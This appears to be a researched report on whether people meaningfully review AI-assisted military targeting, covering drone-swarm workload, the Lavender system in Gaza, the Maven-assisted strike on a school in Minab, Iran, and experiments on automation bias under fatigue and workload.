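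An ordinary soldier might do worse than the two commanders, who had both helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week. They also had colleagues who changed batteries, watched for accidents and sometimes told them which tactics to order. The workload scores are estimates from a model that had never been fitted to this task, so they could be too high or too low. Stress seems to have inflated the physical part of the score, but averaging the visual load could hide overload when a commander had most to look at.

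### Moving a swarm and judging its targets

At Fort Campbell, printed square codes stood in for enemies, bombs and civilians. A robot's camera read the code, and software looked up what it represented and put the matching icon on the commander's display. A correctly read code left no doubt about who was hostile, so the commander never had to decide whether a man was carrying a rifle.

The commander also could not easily have checked. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, the network could carry few of them and robots kept losing contact. Inside buildings, there was no live video. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that software which had to recognise real objects would make more mistakes, and that this could increase the commander's workload. They expect that even a few video feeds would also increase it.

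An operator can move 60 robots with one order, but has to judge separately whether each of 60 people is a lawful target. Suppose 50 drones each find one possible target an hour, and an operator needs three minutes to judge each one properly, which adds up to 150 minutes of work an hour. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, the operator has 42 minutes an hour, enough for 14 targets. The other 36 would have to wait, go to someone else or get a much shorter look.

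These numbers are illustrative, and some missions would produce far fewer targets. A swarm that only searches might need no decisions about force, and a commander could send it to watch a building for hours before anyone considered an attack. But if the swarm finds many targets at once, better movement controls will not shorten the time a person needs to judge them. Such controls may make the problem worse, because a swarm that moves more efficiently finds targets faster.

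Watching individual drones also seems to get harder when their number rises suddenly. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of four to 24 coloured drones. One drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour. Accuracy changed little when the number of drones differed by two from the previous clip, but it fell when there were eight more and improved when there were eight fewer.

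When the number of robots had fallen slightly, viewers tended to report a higher workload than when it had stayed the same, so a commander who has just lost a few robots may not feel immediate relief. Naming a colour is far simpler than identifying a person. Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of this monitoring. They also consider a universal limit on swarm size impractical, because the limit depends on the task, the controls and the behaviour of the swarm.

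### The Air Force's drone wingmen

The US Air Force plans to give fighter pilots control of a smaller group of much more capable machines, uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) that will fly with their fighters. According to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026), the service has ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. It expects them to begin entering service around the end of the decade and wants at least 500 by 2032. F-22 pilots are due to be the first to control them from the air. Officials and manufacturers have suggested three to eight drones per fighter, but it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage.

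The pilot is meant to give the drones broad instructions and let software fly them, as the OFFSET commanders did. Most work on the controls has focused on touchscreens in the cockpit. But a fighter pilot also has an aircraft to fly and may have to evade missiles, while the OFFSET commanders stood in a building and had no other vehicle to operate.

In the fan-out example, a drone that needs 15 seconds of attention after every 60 seconds alone takes up a fifth of a person's time. If flying and fighting take half of the pilot's attention, the pilot can manage only two such drones instead of five. To manage eight, the pilot would need drones that could work alone for 225 seconds, or nearly four minutes, between interventions. A drone might well fly a patrol route for that long, but it is much less likely to go that long in a dogfight without needing a decision.

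Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a simulation conference on 1 December 2026 about a "massive cognitive load that is literally overwhelming the ability of our operators". He was speaking of operators in general, but he also said that data from every available sensor on the drones would go to a person responsible for lethal decisions about "where to point, what to shoot, and where to go after". He warned that once all of it was connected, "we risk drowning people in the data". Cropsey helps to oversee the service's research and testing, so his warning carries more weight than an outside critic's would, though he gave no measurements.

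Flight trials have so far shown mainly that the controls work. An F-22 pilot first controlled an FQ-44 prototype in early October, according to D'Urso (2026) in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, says the pilot gave it "high-level directives". A flight with one drone is weak evidence about controlling three, let alone eight, and the 2025 and 2026 trials seem to have produced no public workload figures comparable to those from OFFSET. In September, the Air Force was planning to include the drones in their first large exercise, Emerald Flag, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*. Emerald Flag would be a better setting for measuring workload, because pilots would have more to do than control a drone.

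In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, Stassis (2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, sees simulations and exercises as the way to build operators' trust in the drones. That trust would reduce a pilot's workload, since the pilot could leave a drone alone for longer. But Dunlap's operators also trusted their drones, and they destroyed the wrong things. A simulator in which the drones are always right would teach pilots the same habit of trusting them, as drills taught the Patriot crews to trust their system.

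Cropsey proposes a system that, like a phone, is complex inside but easy to use. He wants the decision to be "largely intuitive" for a person in the heat of battle. Ease of use is surely the right aim for the controls, because a pilot who does not have to hunt through menus has more time to think. It is a risky aim for the decision to attack, where Sharkey warns against fast, automatic judgment. A display could save a pilot ten seconds by putting the drone's picture of a target next to the reasons for doubting it, or by leaving those reasons out.

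## How long humans look at AI target lists in Gaza and Iran

A pilot directing drones in a dogfight may have seconds to judge a target. The staff who plan an air campaign usually have longer for each one, but software can now help them prepare a thousand targets a day. In Gaza, an Israeli intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person an AI system had marked for killing. In Iran, the United States used AI to help it strike more than 1,000 targets in a day, one of which was a primary school. Hurried review played a part in both cases, but orders explain more of the Gaza approvals than strain does, and US databases had listed the school as a military site for years.

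### From data to an approved strike

Targeting software gathers satellite images, intercepted communications and other intelligence, looks for signs of military targets, and gives staff a list with locations and priorities. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describes how the American military decides what to attack. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. Staff nominate targets, legal advisers review them, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves them. The same steps apply whether a person or a program suggested the target.

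The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a further, optional step called target vetting, so people can catch a mistake at five points.

| Stage | What a person should ask |
|---|---|
| Upkeep of the database | Is the site still what the entry describes? |
| Target vetting (optional) | Is the intelligence behind the target accurate? |
| Legal review | Would an attack be lawful, given these facts? |
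| Command approval | Should we strike it, and when? |
| Assessment after the strike | What did we hit? |

Lawyers and commanders depend heavily on facts that other people supply. If an entry describes a school as a naval building, a conscientious lawyer with plenty of time may still approve it.

### How Lavender marked people

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in Gaza. They described a system called Lavender, which learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the groups' armed wings. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. Four of the officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. A sister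 system, known as the Gospel or Habsora, marks buildings. The Conversation relays an earlier +972 report that this second system generated targets "almost automatically".

In earlier wars, senior commanders were the only people the army bombed in their homes, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence against each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, which made the list far too long to check that way. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had chosen someone.

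If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not members. The officers described typical mistakes, such as marking police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people using a militant's old phone.

The true number could be quite different. Sampling error is a small part of the uncertainty, since a 10% error rate in a sample of 300 would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 7% to 13%. Changes in the targeting threshold matter more. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers. The error rate in a sample taken at one threshold is therefore a poor guide to that of a list drawn up at another.

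### What a 20-second check could catch

One officer told Abraham that he or she normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The officers said this was the only check the army required before bombing the homes of suspected junior militants. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably there by mistake.

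Suppose Lavender marks 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and two of those ten are women. A reviewer who checks only that each target is male removes the two women and approves the 98 men, 90 marked correctly and eight wrongly. Since the reviewer approves every man, the approval of any man is a rubber stamp. The number of women is invented, but this conclusion does not depend on it.

Even an officer who spent 20 minutes confirming that a target was male would have approved the policeman and the militant's cousin.

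A longer review was also feasible. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts for one reviewer. At half an hour each, they take 18,500 hours, which 100 reviewers could finish in about 23 shifts. Half an hour is 90 times as long as 20 seconds, though it may still be too little to establish that someone belongs to an armed group. Another officer defended the army's choice by saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and time.

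### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military denied to Abraham that it kept such a kill list or used AI to decide who was a militant. It called the systems "auxiliary tools" and said that an analyst must independently examine each target and verify that it is legitimate. According to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, the military also denied having any policy "to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes", and had acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

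Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the military's and the officers' accounts at least partly compatible. In both, software sorts the data first and a person approves the result. They differ on whether an analyst weighed the evidence in between. The military may be accurately describing its rules and the officers their actual work, since a written directive could require this step while commanders told officers to skip it.

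The officers' testimony is detailed and consistent, but it is anonymous, and the figure of 20 seconds comes from one person's description of their own habits. B. spoke of "just a few seconds". Neither figure is an average for the army. In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says the New York Times later confirmed another of his findings, that officers could knowingly kill up to 20 civilians to reach one suspected junior militant. That supports his account of permissive rules, but it does not confirm how long anyone looked at a target. An inquiry with access to the software's records might settle how long officers looked, if the records show when an officer opened and approved each file.

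### Maven and the pace of the Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines surveillance, logistics and intelligence data on one screen. The US version runs partly on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to the Washington Post, Maven suggested targets for the campaign against Iran, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that Maven helped choose the weapons.

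The campaign began on 28 February 2026. The figures in the table come from O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Washington Post, and a sworn statement by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | more than 1,000 |
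| First 96 hours | 2,000 | 500 |
| To 11 March | 5,500 | about 460 |
| First month | 13,000 | about 430 |

The counts may cover slightly different things. O'Connor describes a joint campaign, so the total for the month may include Israeli strikes. The Decoder cites a report of more than 3,000 targets in the first days. The table also doesn't show how many targets came from AI. A former senior defense official told the Washington Post that the United States had spent decades developing targets for a possible war with Iran.

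### The school in Minab

In the first hours of the war, at least one US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and Iranian state media have given higher figures.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images examined by the Washington Post show a wall between the school and the base by 2015, separate entrances for the school by early 2016, and a play area by 2017. An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

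The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the play area was already there, so a careful look at it might still have raised doubts.

People who knew about the strike gave the Washington Post different accounts of the intended target. One said planners had identified the building as a factory and approved it. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

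In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports a more serious failure. Cohen's sources said the databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed those warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets.

Bloomberg published a longer account of the unreleased investigation in September 2026. According to Erfan's summary of it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), investigators blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Maven helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some of them expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there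 was no evidence its software was at fault. But after the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

According to the same account, US Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. A Central Command spokesman quoted by TribLive denied that only one person remained, but gave no other number.

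The Pentagon has not published its findings. Associated Press (2026) noted in July that the government had not directly accepted blame. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the findings would stay unpublished until after the 3 November elections. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that they were still secret. Nearly everything known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame.

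### How far AI was responsible

Erfan's headline overstates the case, since the investigators reportedly named reliance on AI as one of several causes. In March, *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (Newser, 2026) relayed a Semafor report in which former military officials and others blamed human intelligence failures. The former official who spoke to the Washington Post warned against assuming Maven was involved, because the site was probably on an older list.

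No published evidence shows that Maven or Claude misidentified the school as a military building, or that a reviewer saw a doubtful recommendation and approved it without reading it. It is also unclear who approved the target and whether anyone did the optional vetting. The wrong database entry was enough to mislead both people and software.

AI could still have contributed, because it let a small staff process many more old entries than they could recheck and gave some of them the false impression that the software was rechecking the entries. Those staff members misunderstood their equipment, as did the Patriot tactical director who did not expect a ready launcher to fire.

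Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. By that argument, the military is responsible, whichever program sorted the list. That seems right, since recent commercial images of the site were available to anyone.

### The arithmetic of review time

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target can review 180 an hour, or 1,440 in an eight-hour shift without a break. At that rate, one person could in theory approve every target from the first day in Iran in less than six hours.

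Suppose ten reviewers are on duty at all times. Together they have 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes a day, or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. This takes 30 people a day working eight-hour shifts. With only ten people working one shift each, the time falls to 4.8 minutes per target.

| Time per target | Work for 1,000 targets | Eight-hour shifts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 0.7 |
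| 4.8 minutes | 80 hours | 10 |
| 14.4 minutes | 240 hours | 30 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 125 |
| 4 hours | 4,000 hours | 500 |

These times are too high because they don't account for meals, handovers and hard cases. If reviewers, like the drone operators in earlier studies, do worse when busy more than 70% of the time, keeping them below that level cuts the 14.4 minutes per target to about ten. The averages also assume targets arrive evenly through the day. If half of them arrive in the two hours before a deadline, the ten reviewers have 1,200 minutes for 500 targets, or 2.4 minutes each.

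The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets for Iran, so these staffing figures are hypothetical. But they show how to test an assurance of human control. If a command discloses how many reviewers and targets it had, readers can calculate the most time it could have spent on each target.

### What a proper check requires

A reviewer checking a building needs to know what it is used for now, how recent the evidence is, and whether a second source confirms it. The reviewer must also look for signs of civilians and estimate how many the weapon would kill. For a person, the reviewer must establish that they belong to an armed group, confirm that the phone or house is theirs, and find out who else is there. Comparing the Minab entry with a recent satellite image might have taken a few minutes, but confirming that someone is a militant and not just someone with the same name could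 take days.

The quality of a check depends on the accuracy of the information as well as the time spent. Ten minutes with a current picture of the school would have been more useful than a day studying an entry that listed it as a naval building.

A short final review can also be sound if others did the work earlier. If an analyst has spent a week establishing that a site is a missile store, a commander may need only a minute to confirm that nothing has changed. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets before the war. If that meant 5,000 hours, it would come to about 34 minutes for each of the 8,900 targets that the two had struck by 11 March, not counting any later review.

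But earlier work counts only if it covered that particular target and is still valid. In Gaza, according to the officers, nobody had examined most of the junior targets individually, and the army relied on checks of a sample instead. In Minab, analysts had examined the site, but their work was out of date. Three people familiar with US vetting told the Washington Post that the speed and scale of the campaign may have kept older targets from being reviewed again.

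### Commanders' assurances

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. Joseph Votel, who held the same post from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command used to leave a lot of intelligence unexamined because it had too few analysts. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it.

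Votel makes a good point, because software that reads everything could find evidence that a target is civilian as well as evidence that it is military. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such tools and so do not get them. Cooper's assurance may well be true, but a person could have made the final decision on the school without knowing about the children in it.

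Witnesses made a similar argument on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, quotes the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn said that people who make the final decision often lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. The three things she lists closely match the definition of meaningful human control. Approval without them may not amount to control, but faster decisions are not in themselves evidence that more decisions are wrong.

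### Strain or orders

Fatigue probably made little difference to the Gaza approvals. The officers said their superiors told them in effect to treat Lavender's choice as an order, required them to check only that the target was a man, allowed many civilian deaths and shouted for more targets. Under those instructions, fatigue could at most have made an officer fail to notice that a target was a woman.

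B., one of the officers, cited emotional strain on people as a reason to rely on the machine. He said that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The worry is reasonable, but a list with a 10% error rate does not improve a grieving officer's judgment.

In Iran, strain is a more plausible contributor. A person familiar with US targeting told the Washington Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed analysts at Central Command, though this has not been established. The other reported causes would have affected rested staff too.

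| Reported cause | What rest or a lighter workload might have changed |
|---|---|
| The 2019 note sat in an unconnected tool | Little, though a reviewer with more time might have searched elsewhere |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old data | Probably nothing, if they chose speed knowingly |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old data | Little without better training |
| Staff had minutes instead of hours | A lighter workload could have helped a great deal, and sleep much less |

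Reviewers were short of time largely because of orders to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. The Pentagon had also cut the staff who might have objected to some of those targets. Experiments can test whether people under strain defer to software more readily, but not what a reviewer in this campaign would have done with another hour.

### Checking after the strike

Lewis thinks that whether anyone checks a decision afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine made it. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can make the same mistakes faster.

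The US military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages. It completed the first two for Minab within a week, which indicated that American forces had hit the school. According to Cohen, commanders had still not ordered the third and most thorough stage by early July. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage. But Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from their interviews, while other commanders kept choosing targets in Iran.

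## Experiments on whether strain makes people defer to machines

Orders, deadlines and software all pushed the officers who reviewed target lists for Gaza and Iran towards approval, so their decisions cannot show the effect of strain alone. Researchers can isolate that effect in an experiment by keeping the instructions and software the same and changing only the person's state. Experiments show that people often follow wrong advice from a machine, but give much less support to the idea that strain makes this worse. In the most direct test of sleep loss, tired people followed wrong advice less often than rested ones.

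### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. A person who acts on wrong advice from a machine makes a commission error, such as approving a strike on a school because the software listed it as a military site. A person who fails to act because the machine gave no warning makes an omission error.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the Vincennes as an example and says that the Aegis system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. But Aegis did not identify aircraft types, and the crew seems to have misread or overlooked the altitude it showed rather than distrusted it.

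Researchers need to measure both errors, because someone who ignores the machine altogether will never follow its wrong advice.

People may also be averse to some kinds of machine advice and not others. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical military decisions, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Many participants doubted that the robot understood morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them mentioned following it blindly, though people who defer to a machine may not notice it. Another participant called the robot "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. If soldiers commonly think this way, their aversion will do little to keep them from deferring to a system like Lavender, whose output is a claim about who someone is, not a moral recommendation.

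### Deciding whether to kill on random advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 university students in a laboratory and one with 423 American adults online. Each participant flew a simulated drone to 12 destinations. At each one, eight aerial photographs appeared for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could reconsider before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the instructions included pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

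The robot's opinion was worthless. It disagreed with the participant in half of the trials, whoever was right.

| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision on whether to kill when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

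After a disagreement with the robot, the online participants' identifications were less accurate than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box.

Deferring to the robot may have been reasonable given what the participants believed about it. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they could not find out that the robot was guessing, and those online rated it as more capable than themselves. Suppose a participant is right 65% of the time and believes the robot is right 80% of the time. On those figures, the robot alone would be right in 0.35 × 0.8 = 28% of trials, and the participant alone in 0.65 × 0.2 = 13%. The robot would be right in about two out of three disagreements, so it would make sense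 to defer to it. The mistake was to believe the robot was capable, when it had introduced itself as fallible and never shown any skill. Operators are in a similar position if nobody tells them which of their earlier approvals were wrong.

The experiments have two important limits as evidence about rubber-stamping. They included no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred just as often to a colleague. Participants also could not check anything, because the marked photograph was gone. Their mistake therefore differs from that of a reviewer who could open a recent satellite image but does not bother.

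### Who defers most

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave them a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time.

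People with a little knowledge of AI were the most willing to follow its advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an algorithm's advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every practice round right.

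Much of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not in itself an error. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given them 2.5, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice.

Kahn and colleagues addressed part of this problem by counting wrong advice separately. In May 2025, they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of a similar age and had also attended university. The analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. (Their unadjusted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%,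 are lower because they also count rounds in which the advice was right.)

The gap may be wider than in these figures, because wrong advice can't mislead someone who has already chosen the wrong answer. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the comparison group 52%. If each group did as well in the real rounds before receiving advice, the wrong advice misled cadets in about 11% of the rounds in which it could have (8.3 ÷ 77) and the comparison group in about 35% (18.2 ÷ 52). These estimates are rough, since only the real rounds had time limits.

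The two groups seemed equally prone to algorithm aversion, with 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the others' counted as rejections of correct advice. These figures are hard to interpret because, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer. Only about half of the rounds included correct advice, so the cadets "rejected" nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. In most of those rounds, they had probably already chosen the right answer and had nothing to change.

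Military training may explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice better, but the study can't establish this. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the comparison group had answered three years earlier, when people had less experience of AI tools. The cadets were also more sceptical of AI. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans on balance, while in the comparison group the share who agreed was 27 percentage points higher than the share who disagreed.

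More encouragingly, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with "extensive testing and training" as for one still in training, while the comparison group barely distinguished between the two. It is sensible to give more weight to a better-tested adviser, but doing so requires accurate information about the testing. The watch on the Gettysburg, for example, did not know that its identification equipment was faulty.

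### Does a heavy workload make it worse?

The best support for a link between strain and deference comes from research on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in experts as well as novices. An operator with ten screens may therefore pay the least attention to the automated one.

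A reliable machine can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of studies in which people made more errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is a serious difficulty for targeting software, because as it becomes more accurate, reviewers have less reason to look for the remaining errors.

But a heavier workload does not always make people accept more wrong advice. Researchers in Australia gave medical students a simulated prescribing system whose software offered correct advice, wrong advice or no advice. Between 52% and 66% of students followed the wrong advice, depending on the conditions, but neither complex cases nor interruptions made a difference. In a related analysis, students who made omission errors had a significantly lower mental workload than those who did not.

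Relying on the software may have caused the low workload, since people who skip a check have less to think about. The low workload is therefore not evidence that giving operators less to do would make them defer more. The finding on complexity and interruptions is more informative because the experimenters controlled both. The interruptions may have been too mild to reproduce the strain of a night in an operations centre, but the result is still evidence against the idea that any extra load increases deference.

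Horowitz and Kahn's survey also put participants under mild pressure in the later rounds, giving them less time and showing them less of the aircraft. Participants changed their answers more often in these rounds, by 3.5 percentage points after an algorithm's advice and 4.1 points after a human's. This is weak evidence that pressure makes people defer to machines, because the increase was at least as large with a human adviser. Participants also had a good reason to rely on advice when a wing or tail was hidden. Because the hard rounds always came last, the increase could also partly reflect boredom or growing familiarity with the test.

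### After 20 hours awake

In the most direct test of sleep loss, 32 engineering students in Germany supervised a simulated life-support system that developed leaking valves and other faults. When an alarm sounded, a decision aid named the cause. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on the relevant readings, or simply accept it, before ordering a repair. For half the students, the aid could also carry out the repair once they confirmed it.

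Each student worked one four-hour session during the day and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. The researchers warned everyone that the aid was not perfect, but it then gave 36 correct diagnoses in a row. Near the end of the second session, it gave a wrong one. Sixteen students encountered this error during the day and 16 at night.

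| | Day | Night, after more than 20 hours awake |
|---|---|---|
| Average reaction time in a separate test | 293 ms | 309 ms |
| Time from alarm to repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Necessary readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Tired students reacted more slowly but checked more, and only one of them followed the wrong diagnosis. If tiredness made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The groups were small and each student faced only one wrong diagnosis, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the students also checked more throughout the night sessions, a result based on many faults and all 32 students.

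The difference in checking seems to explain who followed the wrong diagnosis. Among the students who encountered the error during the day, those who followed the diagnosis had looked at an average of 61.5% of the readings they needed, while the others had looked at all of them.

The researchers think that tired people keep up their performance on the task they consider most important and let it decline on others. The students knew that they were tired and took more care over the repairs, but they found the night sessions harder and responded more slowly to a secondary task. Students with the more automated aid also had more trouble at night when they had to go back to diagnosing faults without it.

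This kind of compensation requires spare time, and the students had plenty. Only six or seven faults occurred in each 40-minute block, so they could easily spend three more seconds on a check. A reviewer with 1,000 targets to approve by the evening would need 50 extra minutes to take the same extra care (3 × 1,000 ÷ 60).

A quick check can still be useful, though. The tired students looked at nearly all the relevant evidence in about 23 seconds, barely longer than the Israeli officer took to check only that each target was a man. The simulator put that evidence one click away, and the researchers had told the students to look at it.

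### At five in the morning

In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used the same life-support simulator to test whether the time of day has a similar effect without a night of lost sleep. Forty-nine people took part at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. The 5 a.m. group again monitored the system more closely. When the aid first gave a wrong diagnosis, this group took more steps to check it than they had for a correct one, while the 5 p.m. group checked both to the same extent.

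The extra checking did not lead to better repairs. On average, 17% of repair attempts after the first wrong diagnosis were correct, and the groups did not differ significantly. The oxygen or nitrogen levels also stayed outside the safe range for about as long in both groups. Checking shows that a person has not simply deferred to the machine, but it is useful only if the person can interpret the readings. The participants had trained for about an hour and a half on two tasks, so many of them probably could not interpret the readings.

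The early hour did harm performance on the other task, in which people had to steer, manage fuel, answer radio calls and watch indicator lights all at once. When the steering was difficult, they noticed a red warning light 85% of the time in the afternoon but only 64% at 5 a.m. The rest of their performance hardly changed.

Early morning work therefore made people check a machine's advice more and miss more of the signals they had to spot for themselves. In the life-support simulator, a conspicuous alarm marked every fault, so nobody had to spot one unaided. These results are evidence against the simplest version of the rubber-stamp argument, in which a tired operator approves whatever appears on the screen. They do not rule out a tired operator overlooking an error that no alarm marks, like the small civilian figure beside a vehicle. The errors that matter most in a target list are of this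 kind, because the software displays wrong entries the same way as right ones.

### Overload on a submarine watch

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) applies the idea of strain to the supervision of AI in cyber defence. Its example is a sailor on a submarine who tracks nearby vessels, helps to plan the use of weapons and also watches a security display for a network of nearly 1,000 devices. AI investigates suspicious events and writes out its reasoning for the sailor to review, but does so faster than anyone can read. Serious intrusions appear in the same list as outdated printer software.

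Conklin and colleagues expect chronic overload to push the sailor towards either ignoring the display or approving whatever the AI concludes. They propose estimating the sailor's workload from data the submarine already records. For example, more than 15 contacts nearby or three manoeuvres in the past hour would count as a high load, and fewer routine alerts would then reach the sailor.

The paper proposes a design but reports no experiment. It calls its central claim, that conditions such as depth and traffic predict how badly people review the AI's work, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". Even if the claim is right, someone would still have to measure whether sailors more often ignore the display or approve everything. A sailor who ignores the display needs fewer useless alerts, but hiding routine cases could encourage the habit of approving everything, a risk Conklin and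 colleagues recognise.

### How far students can stand in for crews

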